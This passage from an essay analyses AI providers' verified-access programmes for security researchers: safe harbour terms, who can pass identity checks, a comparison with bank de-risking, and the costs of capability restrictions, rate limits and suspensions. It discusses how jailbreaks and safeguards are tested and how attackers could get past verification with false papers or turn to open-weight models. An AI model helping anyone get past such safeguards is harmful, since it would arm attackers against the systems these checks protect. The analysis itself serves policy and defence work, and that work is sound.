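Providers have adopted part of the idea, since verified access resembles reviewing researchers in advance. Anthropic also has a public channel for reporting jailbreaks that unlock dangerous biological information. But its security programme lacks the guarantee, because Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The programme also loosens only the cyber safeguards, so it doesn't help someone studying whether Claude gives dangerous advice about explosives or self-harm.

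OpenAI's terms for its security programme require customers, except some government bodies, to cover third parties' claims arising from use of the access in breach of the terms, and remove the usual limit on what they might owe. A bank could insure against this liability, but two people who hunt for bugs together might lose everything they own.

A provider could give registered researchers a workable safe harbour without promising never to ban them. It could agree to suspend a researcher's access only after a person had read the research plan, unless there was an immediate danger. Anyone who registered, including a criminal, would have to give their name and describe their work. Honest researchers would know that one flagged prompt couldn't end a year-long project.

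### Who can pass the check

Verification clearly helps the people it admits, but others might remain shut out. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for help with exploits, and 9,900 are defenders and 100 are attackers. Without verification, the provider refuses them all.

| Invented group | Defenders | Share who can prove it | Defenders still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large organisations in served countries | 4,000 | 90% | 400 |
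| Small firms and individuals in served countries | 4,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| Anyone in an unserved country | 1,900 | 0% | 1,900 |

The programme admits 5,600 defenders, which cuts the number wrongly blocked by more than half. But 91% of the defenders still shut out work alone, for small firms or in a country that isn't eligible. If five attackers get in with false papers, they make up less than 0.1% of members, but they could do more damage than the 95 attackers who don't get in, because their model refuses much less.

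The objection that verified access favours institutions applies more to some programmes than others. It is fairly weak for Anthropic's Defense Access, since a bug hunter with a passport and a paid plan can apply and may hear back in two days. It is much stronger for Red Team Access, which excludes individuals, and for OpenAI's biology programme.

Nationality and location still matter after someone has proved their identity. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that the organisation could be forced to hand over its access. It also says Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. When OpenAI verifies API customers, it accepts identity documents only from countries it serves, so an Iranian researcher in Toronto may need a Canadian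 document.

Admission also brings a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A testing firm that waits months for approval may lose clients to one that Anthropic approved in the first week. To soften this, OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits, and Anthropic has a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Credits help firms that can't afford the model, but those firms still have to pass the check to use it.

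Verification can fail. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company describes passing Persona's identity check and then being told repeatedly that the account was ineligible. Anthropic had verified the same person immediately. OpenAI's support staff reportedly said they could not escalate the case.

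The researcher suspected a bug, though the cause is unknown. OpenAI warns that repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. It also lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so someone verified through an employer could have trouble getting access for work done at home.

Applicants also give up a lot of information. Anthropic limits what Persona may do with their IDs and selfies, but their prompts may be more sensitive. A security tester's conversations can describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, and anyone who stole 30 days of conversations from many testers would learn ways into those clients' systems. That is a good reason to let customers keep the data on their own servers, as Anthropic plans to do.

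### What banks' customer checks suggest

Banks had to identify their customers long before they began "de-risking", or dropping all their customers in certain trades. IT Brew (2025) compared OpenAI's early identity checks on API customers with these know-your-customer rules. The rules didn't prevent de-risking, and in one respect they made it more likely, because each check made small customers more expensive to keep.

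Barclays dropped Dahabshiil despite having known it for 15 years, which shows that proving who you are doesn't guarantee access. Such proof doesn't make a customer profitable or settle who takes the blame if one of the customer's own clients turns out to be a criminal.

The same calculation could apply to AI providers. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends two hours on an application for advanced access. The review costs $120, half of the first year's revenue from that subscription. Software can check an ID for very little money, but it can't easily judge a research plan, so providers have a reason to offer cheap automated checks for modest access and save careful reviews for big customers. Anthropic's tiers already look somewhat like this, although the company may also be limiting the upper tiers because they are more dangerous.

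The comparison fails in an important way, because a transfer firm refused by a bank often had no account at all, whereas a researcher whom Anthropic turns down can keep using its generally available models and reapply after seven days. Verification adds a level of service above the ordinary one, which protects researchers only as long as the ordinary level stays useful. If providers require verification for more and more work, failing it will start to resemble losing a bank account.

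Banks also had little to gain from proving that a small transfer firm was honest. AI companies have a better reason to spend money on telling good customers from bad ones, because they want security firms and drug developers as customers, and defenders who find flaws make the companies' own software safer.

### Blocking one capability

A provider can also keep the account open and restrict only the dangerous work. Since Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much the restrictions reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific research, the gap between the 5.2 versions was only 0.7 points. The average user therefore loses little, but the average doesn't reflect the loss to a virologist who gets a weaker answer to nearly every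 question.

There is less evidence that the restrictions stop attackers. Anthropic and outside testers found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. This shows that the safeguards are hard to defeat completely, but not how many attacks they prevented, or how often attackers who were refused finished their work with an open-weight model, as Hugging Face's defenders did.

Another option is to give people a model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask it for an exploit. An attacker could still learn something from the list, but would have to develop an exploit without the scanner's help. A small company gets most of what it needs without employing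 anyone who could pass the Red Team check, though the scanner launched only for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans.

Restrictions work badly when users can't see them, because a researcher who gets worse results for no visible reason may blame the experiment and publish the wrong conclusion. Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit on using it to develop competing AI models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The model would have become less effective, without switching users to another one. Goldman (2026) reports that Anthropic abandoned the policy a day after the launch.

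### Slowing or suspending an account

Limiting how fast people can use a model does little against hacking that needs only one success, as GPT-6 Cyber's results show. OpenAI says the model wrote working exploits for 948 of 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities, or 55%. At that rate, an attacker allowed only ten attempts would still expect five or six exploits. The tests used vulnerabilities that the model had been able to reproduce, so a real attacker would probably do worse. A limit low enough to hinder someone scanning thousands of companies for a way in would also slow a defender checking thousands of programs.

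Mistakenly suspending an honest user for a fixed term costs them less than a ban. In the earlier fraud example, a ban cost an honest user $500 and had to prevent 28% of the harm to be worthwhile. If a week's suspension costs $50, it has to prevent only about 3%. A fraudster who would otherwise have used the account for 20 weeks loses 5% of that time, so the suspension would be worthwhile even if the fraud resumed as soon as it ended. Providers haven't published figures on what suspended users do when they return, so it isn't known whether a week's suspension changes anyone's behaviour.

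For a security team responding to a break-in, losing the model for a week could do as much harm as a permanent ban, because the attacker would be gone by the time access returned. A provider could reduce that harm by moving the account to ordinary access for the week instead. OpenAI moves Daybreak members to ordinary access if they don't set up a security key.
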